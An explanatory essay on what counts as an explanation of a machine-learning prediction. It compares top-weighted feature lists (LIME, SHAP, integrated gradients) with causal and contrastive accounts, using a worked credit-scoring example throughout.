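# What Counts as an Explanation of a Model's Prediction: Top-Weighted Features Versus Causal and Contrastive Accounts

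## What it means to explain a prediction

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer has fitted to data. It computes a score, usually a probability or something equivalent, from the features of a case, such as the words of a film review, the regions of a photograph, or an applicant's income and debts. A simple rule then turns the score into an output such as "positive", "boat" or "refuse". Anyone with access to the model can follow each step of this arithmetic, but a large neural network has billions of steps, and someone who followed them would still not know why the model classified a particular review as positive. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to answer that question. They have published hundreds of methods for doing so, but they still disagree about what an explanation is.

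Consider a lender whose model has only four features: a short credit history (*H*), high card use (*U*), a delinquency, meaning a seriously late payment (*D*), and recent credit inquiries (*I*). Each is 1 if adverse and 0 if not. The model computes

*s* = −6 + 4*HU* + 3*D* + 2.5*I*

and the lender refuses the loan when *s* is above 0. The score is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the chance that the applicant defaults divided by the chance that they do not, so a score of 0 means even odds. Because the formula multiplies *H* by *U*, the 4 enters the sum only when both are 1. One applicant has all four marks against them. Their score is 3.5, which corresponds to a 97% chance of default, and the lender refuses. Many explanations compare the case at hand with a second one, the reference input. Here that is an applicant with none of the four marks, whose score is −6 and whose chance of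 default is about a quarter of one percent. The effect sizes 4, 3 and 2.5 come from an example by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*; the −6 and the threshold at 0 are additions for illustration.

### The model and the world

The question of why the lender refused this applicant can be about the model's function (what in the application brought the score to 3.5) or about borrowers (why people with such records fail to repay, if they do). The first question has a definite answer for every score, even if the model is wrong about borrowers.

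How much a model relies on a feature can differ greatly from how much changing that feature would affect the outcome. *FADO* (2026), which presents a method for estimating causal effects from tabular data, illustrates this with five small artificial systems. In one, a variable gets a low value from TreeSHAP, a popular measure of how much a tree-based model relies on each feature, although manipulating that variable would have a large effect on the outcome. This can easily happen when the model's inputs already include a later effect of the variable, because the variable itself may then add little to the prediction.

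A feature can also improve a model's prediction without having any statistical association with what is being predicted. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) discuss these "suppressor" variables in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. For example, if a clinic weighs patients with their clothes on, the weight of the clothes is not a sign of illness, but a model that has both numbers can predict better by subtracting one from the other. Several well-known explanation methods assign importance to such features, which Haufe and colleagues consider a fault in the methods. The explanation still describes the function accurately, since the model does use the weight of the clothes, but it becomes misleading when a doctor reads it as a finding about the disease.

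Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither aim is right in general. They compare two ways of computing the same kind of attribution, on a credit-risk model and on a problem in biological discovery, and each way does better on one of the two problems. This seems sensible, since a biologist uses the model to learn about cells, whereas a refused applicant is affected by the function itself. The lender acted on *s*, whether or not *s* was right.

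### Features that contributed

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an explanation as the collection of features that "have contributed for a given example to produce a decision". The features must belong to a domain that people can make sense of, such as pixels or words, which excludes the long vectors of numbers into which a network converts words. The explanation is usually a heatmap, such as a photograph labelled "boat" with the pixels that most support the label shown in red. For the loan, it would be a number for each of the four features, called an attribution, or a top-k list, which names only the few features with the largest numbers. They consider only trained models and seek what they call functional understanding, a description of how the model behaves from the outside rather than of its inner workings.

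This definition depends almost entirely on what "contributed" means. Montavon and colleagues point out that sensitivity analysis, a common technique that marks the pixels where small changes affect the score most, answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not the more basic question of what makes it a car. The wheels may be the reason for the label even if brightening them slightly would not change the score. So two people can accept the definition, apply it to the same photograph and identify different pixels.

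*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri et al., 2021) lists nine definitions of "explanation" from the literature. Two of them, in almost the same words, define it as the collection of contributing features. Others define it as a simpler model that approximates the complex one, as information about an event's causal history, or as an assignment of causal responsibility.

### What an intervention would change

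The causal entries come from an older tradition in philosophy. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) defends the view that to explain a phenomenon is to give its causes. This view is appealing partly because causes have a direction. The speed at which a star recedes explains the red shift of its light, but not the reverse, even though astronomers know the speed only through the shift. The view also separates knowing that something happened from understanding why, without making understanding mysterious, because understanding is just knowing the causal history as well.

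*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) summarises a further dispute over what makes something a cause. On the counterfactual account, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. On the interventionist account, C is a cause of E if one can change E by intervening on C alone. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalised these ideas in a definition with three conditions. Informally, the cause and the effect both occurred; the effect would not have occurred with some other value of the cause; and the cause contains nothing irrelevant.

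A trained model suits causal analysis unusually well because one can set a feature to a new value, run the model again and read the result. *What is Missing?* (2026) treats a neural network as a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation that determines each one from the others. A counterfactual explanation is then the smallest intervention on the input that changes the actual prediction to a desired one.

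Causal claims about the world are much harder to justify than causal claims about a model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) stresses that they depend on suitable experiments and on assumptions about hidden common causes and measurement, and concludes that attributions based on association can at best suggest hypotheses. This objection is sound when someone offers an attribution as a reason why borrowers default. It has less force against an attribution computed by switching features in the model and recording the score, because that procedure already intervenes on the model, though not on the borrower.

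The contributing-features account may conflict less with the causal account than it appears to. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that anyone who explains a computation commits, at least implicitly, to some causal reading of it. If that is right, the remaining disagreement is about which interventions to make and how to report their effects. One choice is whether to measure effects on the model's score or only on its output label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), which builds on Halpern's definitions, gives an example in which a set of pixels counts as a sufficient explanation of the label even though the network's confidence in that label is only 0.04. Under the paper's stricter notion of a complete explanation, the confidence is 0.757. The first set is therefore enough for someone who cares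 only about the label, but not for someone who wants to account for the score.

Palacio and colleagues hold that some questions deserve non-causal answers, and they define explanation more loosely than causal accounts do, as describing facts in a way that helps a person understand them. This definition is so broad that almost any true and helpful remark about a model counts as an explanation.

### Why this rather than that

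Every event has more causes than anyone would mention in explaining it. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a fire. The oxygen and the spark both caused it, but normally only the spark explains it. Which cause people choose also depends on who is asking. An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to keep food reserves. Lipton proposes that they are asking different questions about the same event. The peasant wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official wants to know why there is one in India rather than in other countries. The event that happened is the fact, and the alternative that did not happen is the foil.

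Lipton argues that explaining why the fact occurred rather than the foil requires citing a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. In his example, Smith contracted paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, and Jones did not. Syphilis explains the contrast if only Smith had it. This explanation does not require the fact to have ruled out the foil, since Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lipton objects that if both men had syphilis, Smith's infection would still meet this condition, because it caused his paresis and would never have caused Jones's, but it would not explain why only Smith fell ill. Lipton admits that his own account is too simple, because most real cases differ in several respects at once, some of which have opposing effects,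 and he leaves open what to cite then.

Miller brought this work to AI researchers in a survey of more than 250 social science publications on explanation. The first finding he lists is that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may want to know why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she didn't let Michael do it. "She was hot" is a good answer to the first question. It is a poor answer to why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would explain turning it on just as well.

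Miller's example of a program that classifies pictures of arthropods by counting a few features shows the same thing in a machine. In its table, beetles have six legs, two wings and two eyes, flies have six legs, two wings and five eyes, and spiders have eight legs. Having six legs explains why the program labeled a picture a beetle rather than a spider. It doesn't explain why the program chose beetle rather than fly, since flies also have six legs, so that answer has to mention the eyes. The picture, the label and the program are the same in both cases. Neither answer lists everything that makes a beetle, which is why Miller, following Lipton, regards contrastive questions as generally easier to answer than plain ones.

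The word "counterfactual" can refer to an imagined alternative to a cause, as in a causal claim (suppose there had been no late payment), or to an outcome, as in a contrastive question (suppose the lender had approved). Miller uses the word only for the first and calls the second a "foil".

It is still an open question whether every why-question has a foil. Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think some do not, because a person who is merely curious may want the whole uninterrupted causal history. When people have a contrast in mind, it can be between two properties, two objects or two times. For example, the refused applicant may be asking why the lender refused them rather than approved them, why it refused them but accepted a neighbour, or why it refused them this year after accepting them last year.

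### Faithful or merely convincing

The studies of people that Miller collects are good evidence of what people ask for and find satisfying in an explanation, but they cannot show what a given model did. Miller even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be preferable if the aim is to win trust or to get someone to act in a beneficial way, but it would be dangerous to allow this in a loan decision.

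Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. For instance, a second system trained on human-written reasons may produce convincing explanations of a model's outputs, but nothing in that training ties them to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge will take the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

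They therefore argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. People who could judge whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the reasons a human expert would give has the same defect, since it rewards an explanation for matching what the model should have done. Wrong predictions need faithful explanations as much as correct ones do.

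An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that such a system is useful, but they deny that this kind of usefulness is evidence of faithfulness.

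Testing for faithfulness is harder than defining it. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions: that models which always make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions about them, and that parts of the input contribute independently. All three are open to doubt. Two programs can compute the same answers in different ways, and the last assumption fails wherever features have an effect only in combination. An explanation also simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to replace the verdict "faithful" or "unfaithful" with degrees of faithfulness, which may differ across tasks and regions of the input.

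Shanklin and colleagues point out that an explanation can be accurate only if it contains a definite claim, and a bare list of features does not. A lender that names two features may mean that the refusal depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. If the lender gives a number for each feature, it may mean to predict how far the score would move, or only to rank the features. The same list can be accurate on one reading and inaccurate on another, so someone has to settle which reading is intended before asking whether the explanation is faithful.

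### What the explanation is for

What counts as a good explanation depends largely on who wants it and why. A developer who has found a wrong prediction needs to know which feature caused the error, and an unfaithful explanation leads them to fix the wrong thing. An auditor may want to know whether a forbidden characteristic had any influence at all, and a list of the two strongest features is little help if that characteristic came third. Someone appealing a refusal needs to find the entries in the record that could be wrong and would matter if they were. Someone asking for advice needs to know of a change they can make. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model but useless in practice, because it requires the applicant to be a different age.

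Advice also involves the world outside the model. Paying down a credit card changes *U* and may change the score, but experiments on the function cannot show whether it makes the applicant more likely to repay the loan.

Researchers rarely spell out which of these needs they have in mind. Moshkovitz and colleagues, in a paper calling for firmer foundations at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers formally defined their objective, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, so at least 45% claimed to test it without such a definition. These figures are approximate. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

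They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, at 58.8% each, followed by debugging at 52.9%. Only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations. The top two goals concern the world and the user, and neither is quite the same as knowing why the model gave an output. Of the respondents, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more likely to reply. Still, the preference for feature attribution is clear. It accounted for only 18% of the conference papers, but 70.6% of respondents had used it, across 16 different techniques. Respondents as a whole chose their methods more often for ease of implementation than for the rigorous research behind them.

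## Ranking the features by weight

Once every feature has an attribution, picking the *k* largest is trivial, so methods for making a top-*k* list differ mainly in how they compute the attributions.

### Why a nonlinear model has no single weight per feature

A linear model is the easy case because it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a second lender computes *s* = −6 + 2*H* + 2*U* + 3*D* + 2.5*I*. For the applicant with all four marks, weight times value gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. These add up to 9.5, the difference between the applicant's score of 3.5 and the reference score of −6. If the reference input has values other than 0, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. These contributions don't need to be estimated, and a late payment counts the same for every applicant.

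In the first lender's model, *H* has no such weight, since it adds 4 points if the applicant has high card use and nothing otherwise. Removing each mark in turn from the refused application lowers the score by 4 for *H*, 4 for *U*, 3 for *D* and 2.5 for *I*. These drops total 13.5 points, when there are only 9.5 to explain, because the procedure counts the same 4 points twice. Adding each mark by itself to a clean application undercounts instead, since *H* and *U* get nothing and the total is only 5.5.

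For smooth functions, a natural substitute for the weight is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes multiplying each feature's gradient by the feature's distance from a nearby reference point. A feature then gets a large number only if it differs from the reference and the score responds to it. In the paper's example, a small network predicts that a sample of concrete will be weak. Low cement content and young age count towards weakness, and a large amount of blast furnace slag counts against it.

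This works less well for deep networks, whose gradients can be very erratic. Samek and colleagues fed an image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself, so an explanation based on that gradient would be mostly noise.

### LIME: fitting a linear model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed replacing the complex model with a linear one that only has to be accurate near the input in question. They called the method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME treats each word as present or absent, even if the model itself works with long vectors of numbers. It then takes these steps:

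1. Make thousands of copies of the text with random words deleted.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*d*²/σ²), where *d* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Choose *K* words with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores using only those *K* words.

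The fitted weights are the attributions. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In 2016, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees, here 1,000) and about ten minutes for a large image network.

The ranking depends on how strongly LIME favors versions close to the original. The credit application has sixteen versions, since each of its four marks is either there or not. Suppose LIME uses all of them and fits a constant and one weight for each mark. If each removed mark halves a version's weight in the fit, *H* and *U* get about 2.7 each, *D* gets 3 and *I* gets 2.5. If each removed mark cuts the version's weight to a quarter, *H* and *U* rise to 3.2 and lead the list. *H* makes a difference of almost 4 points close to the refused application, but often makes none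 further away.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour covers the whole image. And if the model's score is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. The user can measure how well the linear model fits the sampled copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing that measurement with the explanation.

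### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. His answer can be applied to a prediction by treating the features as the members and the score difference as the earnings. The method starts from the reference input, switches the features one at a time to their actual values, and records how much the score changes at each switch. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages each feature's change over all orders.

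Four features can be switched in 24 orders. *D* adds 3 points in every order and *I* adds 2.5. *H* adds 4 points in the 12 orders where *U* is switched first and nothing in the other 12, so it averages 2. *U* also averages 2, because it adds 4 points only when *H* is switched first. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for *H*, 2 for *U*, 3 for *D* and 2.5 for *I*, which add up to 9.5, so a list of the top two features contains the delinquency and the recent inquiries. The second lender's linear model has the same four contributions, although the two models differ on applicants with only one of *H* and *U*.

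The usual formula groups the orders by which features came earlier:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For *H*, only sets that contain *U* matter. {*U*}, {*U*, *D*} and {*U*, *I*} each have a weight of 1/12, and {*U*, *D*, *I*} has a weight of 1/4. These weights add up to 1/2, so *H* gets half of 4, which is 2.

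Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the score difference.
- **Symmetry:** two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the score gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

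The credit model shows why these conditions allow only one attribution. By linearity, we can divide the terms 4*HU*, 3*D* and 2.5*I* separately. Only *D* affects 3*D*, so *D* gets all 3 and the other features get none of it. Likewise, *I* gets 2.5. *H* and *U* play identical roles in 4*HU*, so each gets 2. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of current methods, that the general proof works the same way, because any *v* can be written as a sum of such terms.

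*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley values into wide use for explaining predictions, under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of the same form: a starting value plus a number for each feature that is present. Among explanations of this form, only Shapley values reproduce the score exactly, give nothing to missing features, and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more in every combination. LIME with its original settings does not guarantee all three properties.

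The main difficulty with Shapley values is computing them, because the formula needs the score for every subset of features. That means 16 runs of the model for four features but over a million for twenty. One solution is to average over a random sample of feature orders. Another is Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights. With four features, versions of the input that keep one or three of them count twice as much as versions that keep two, and the fit must be exact for the full input and for the reference. If the regression uses every version, it returns exactly the Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly without sampling.

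### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a defect of the plain gradient. Take a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. If the feature is 2, the slope there is zero, so the gradient gives the feature no credit even though nothing else could have raised the score. Their solution is to move in a straight line from the reference input *x*′ to the actual input *x* and collect the slopes along the way:

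IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) ] dα

α is the fraction of the line covered so far. A feature's attribution is its total change along the line times the average slope with respect to that feature.

The attributions add up to the score difference because, over a very short step, the score changes by the sum, over all features, of the slope times the distance moved. Adding up all the steps shows that *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) equals the sum of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, they replace the integral with 20 to 300 steps and recommend checking that the attributions add up to the score difference. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was so nonlinear.

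Applying this to the credit model requires letting the marks take values between 0 and 1, even though no one can have half a delinquency. Along the line, all four marks equal α, so the slope for *H* is 4α, which averages 2. The slopes for *D* and *I* stay at 3 and 2.5, and the result is the same as before.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, however. Suppose a model's score is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one at every point after the start of the straight line between those values. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

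A stronger argument for integrated gradients is that it takes less computation than Shapley values. The Shapley calculation averages over many orders of adding features, and for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features, even one order takes 10,000 runs of the model. However, integrated gradients needs a model with usable gradients, which excludes decision trees.

The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats symmetric features equally, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the claim with different axioms. One result is that, among methods that follow a single path on which no feature ever moves backwards, integrated gradients is the only one that treats symmetric features equally and is unaffected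 by units, so that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Shapley values and integrated gradients are therefore each unique under their own axioms, and a user still has to decide which axioms to adopt.

### What the user has to choose

After picking a method, the user still has several choices to make. In the credit model, changing just one of them changes the two-item list. All the rows below show Shapley values for the same refused applicant.

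| Calculation | *H* | *U* | *D* | *I* | Two-item list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, reference with no marks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | *D*, *I* |
| Log-odds, reference with a short credit history only | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | *U*, *D* |
| Log-odds, *H* and *U* grouped as one feature | 4 (joint) | 4 (joint) | 3 | 2.5 | *H* with *U*, *D* |
| Probability in percentage points, reference with no marks | 26.4 | 26.4 | 24.4 | 19.6 | *H*, *U* |

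The second row uses a different reference input, an applicant whose only mark is a short credit history. This person's score is also −6, so there are still 9.5 points to divide. But *H* is now the same in both applications and gets no points, while *U* adds 4 points in every order, so high card use moves from joint last place to first.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports the same effect with integrated gradients on a neural network. The paper concludes that neither of two conflicting pictures is wrong, because "only the question differs", and warns that a variable may look important only because it is far from the chosen reference. The choice of reference should therefore depend on the question. A clean record makes sense if the applicant wants to know what counted against them, and an average customer if they want to know what sets them apart from others.

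For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture as the reference because it contains no objects and gets a score near zero. But a pixel that is also black in the input image can never get any credit, even if it belongs to a black cat. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of personal data rarely have any neutral reference. Averaging the attributions over many real people avoids relying on a single reference, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that the result then depends on which people are in the sample.

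Shapley values also depend on what "removing" a feature means. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the axioms fix a unique division only after someone has defined *v*(*S*), and that different definitions give very different results. One definition replaces the removed features' values with those of the reference input or of randomly drawn people. Another averages the score over people in the data who match the applicant on the features in *S*. When features are correlated, replacement can run the model on combinations that do not occur, which matching avoids.

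But matching can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and matching still gave attributions to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such attributions that a model relies on a forbidden characteristic. Replacement always gives an ignored feature zero, so it seems the better choice for questions about the function. Chen and colleagues described this same division between model and data.

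The user also decides what counts as one feature. If the lender treats a short history with high card use as a single feature, that feature gets all 4 points and ranks first. Coarse groups are easier to read and keep interacting features together, while fine ones show exactly which entry mattered. Grouping a feature's values can also change its attribution. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a 22-year-old whose age lost almost all its attribution when the researchers replaced ages with age ranges, because 22 no longer stood out.

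The effect is sometimes smaller. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping ages on a fixed random forest that predicts income, and the rankings barely changed. Running LIME a second time changed its ranking more than the grouping did. It is therefore worth running a method twice on the same input before interpreting a difference between two lists.

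The last row of the table keeps the original reference and features but measures the score as a probability. *H* and *U* now rank highest because probability changes slowly near 0 and 1 and quickly in between, and the 4 points they produce together can cross most of the steep part. Log-odds matches the way the model adds things up, but probability is easier for most people to understand. Whoever publishes the list should at least say which one it uses.

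There is little theory about how large *k* should be. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest making the list as long as the user can handle. They used ten words in their simulated experiments and six when they asked laypeople to compare two models. For the loan, two items cover 5.5 of the 9.5 points, and a third item would force an arbitrary choice between *H* and *U*, which are tied. One could instead add features until the list covers a stated share of the total. The reader then knows how much is missing, but the list may become long.

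These choices help explain why methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if both methods used the same reference and the same way of removing features. Otherwise, it may only reflect the settings.

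Their survey therefore proposes a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions, covering the score, the features, the reference input, the removal method, the sampling and the tests of the result. A one-paragraph sample entry for a credit-risk model specifies 14 features, the probability of default as the score, 1,000 reference cases from the training data, and exact TreeSHAP values computed by replacement. They recommend TreeSHAP with replacement as the default for tabular data.

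### The case for a short list

Still, a ranked list has advantages. If hundreds of features affect a prediction, nobody can take in all of them, but a busy person will read a few names with numbers. LIME and Kernel SHAP work on any model you can run, even one whose inner workings are secret, so a lender can keep the same form of explanation when it changes its model. Shapley values and integrated gradients also add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the reference score, which is useful when the size of the score matters, as in setting an insurance premium. The axioms help too, because once the reference and the method of removal are settled, anyone who objects to the division has to say which axiom they would give up.

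The most convincing evidence for ranking features by weight comes from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test messages. LIME's lists of heavily weighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test, so choosing by test accuracy alone would have favored the model that did worse on the web pages.

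"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) reports an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of this change may have come from seeing the pictures twice, since no control group saw them twice without explanations. Still, the change is large, and a highlighted patch of snow could plausibly have produced it.

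Integrated gradients has exposed faults in a model's design as well as in its data. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, and noticed that several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They investigated and found that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The exact ranking hardly matters for finding such faults, since "Posting" reveals the fault whether it ranks first or fourth.

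## What a ranking of features leaves out

A developer looking for faults in a model only needs the faulty feature to appear somewhere on the list. A refused applicant is more likely to read the top feature as the reason for the refusal or as the first thing to fix, and in the credit model both readings are wrong.

### Interactions

The Shapley values for the refused applicant are 3 for the delinquency (*D*), 2.5 for the recent inquiries (*I*), and 2 each for the short credit history (*H*) and high card use (*U*). But correcting only one entry lowers the score by 3 for *D*, 2.5 for *I*, and 4 for either *H* or *U*. The two lowest-ranked features therefore have the largest individual effects. Correcting either *H* or *U* lowers the score from 3.5 to −0.5 and the lender approves the loan, while correcting *D* lowers it to 0.5 and the lender still refuses.

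The calculation is correct. A Shapley value averages over the orders in which the marks can be added, and in half of them *H* comes before *U* and adds nothing. But someone who wants to correct one entry is asking only about the case where the other three marks are already present.

There is a good reason to average, though. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, give the example of grass that gets wet from both rain and a sprinkler. Either one alone would wet the grass, so a method that removes one cause at a time gives both zero credit. Shapley values give each half the credit, which seems much more sensible.

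A better reply to the problem is to report interactions as well. An interaction index gives a number to a group of features for what they do together beyond what they do separately. For *H* and *U*, with no other marks, it is the score with both, minus the score with *H* only, minus the score with *U* only, plus the score with neither:

−2 − (−6) − (−6) + (−6) = 4

The Shapley interaction index averages this number over the different settings of the other features. Here the number is 4 in every setting, and every other pair gets 0. The lender could then report 3 for *D*, 2.5 for *I*, 4 for *H* and *U* together, and nothing for *H* or *U* alone. An applicant who reads this can work out that correcting either *H* or *U* removes the whole 4.

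A report that includes interactions can become very long, because twenty features form 190 pairs and over a million groups of all sizes. Reporting only pairs keeps it shorter but misses effects that three features have only in combination. Interaction indices are therefore most useful when a model has a few strong interactions, as this one does.

### Correlated features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe a model with two inputs that outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average output is 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 from the average to divide between the inputs.

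The division depends on how the method removes a feature. Intervention, the replacement method described earlier, draws the missing input at random regardless of the known one, while conditioning, the matching method, draws it only from cases that share the known value.

| Known inputs | Average output, by intervention | Average output, by conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
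| *x*₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of *x*₁ and *x*₂** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** |

Conditioning gives *x*₂ credit even though the model never uses it, because learning that *x*₂ is 1 raises the conditional average from 0.5 to 1. This is consistent with the Shapley axiom that a feature gets no credit if it never changes the score, since the axiom applies to the averages in the table, not to the model itself.

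Janzing and colleagues think it is a mistake to condition on features instead of intervening on them. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. The characteristics may influence one another, but only the entered numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one without changing the rest. Changing the entry for *x*₂ does not change the output. Lundberg and Lee had proposed conditioning as the ideal for SHAP and used intervention as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that intervention was correct all along, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve on it.

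The main objection to intervention is that it runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. A second model that outputs *x*₂ instead agrees with the first on every real case, but intervention gives the whole 0.5 to *x*₂. Conditioning gives both models the same attributions. So the dispute is about whether differences between models matter on inputs that never occur. They matter to an applicant who could change one entry without the other, but not to a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information.

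The experiments by Chen and colleagues support this division. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in order of rank. Following the ranking by intervention lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than following the other ranking. But this result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the score by exactly that feature's Shapley value by intervention.

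Chen and colleagues' biological experiment is more informative. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model. Ranking the genes by conditioning recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by intervention, because a sparse model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. They also found that a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes reduces the need for conditioning, so a scientist can change the model instead of the explanation method.

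Conditioning may also help an auditor who suspects that a model is using a substitute for a forbidden characteristic. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a mortality model had no access to body mass index, but conditioning still gave that feature credit because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. They point out that simpler checks, such as looking at the correlations directly, can also find such substitutes.

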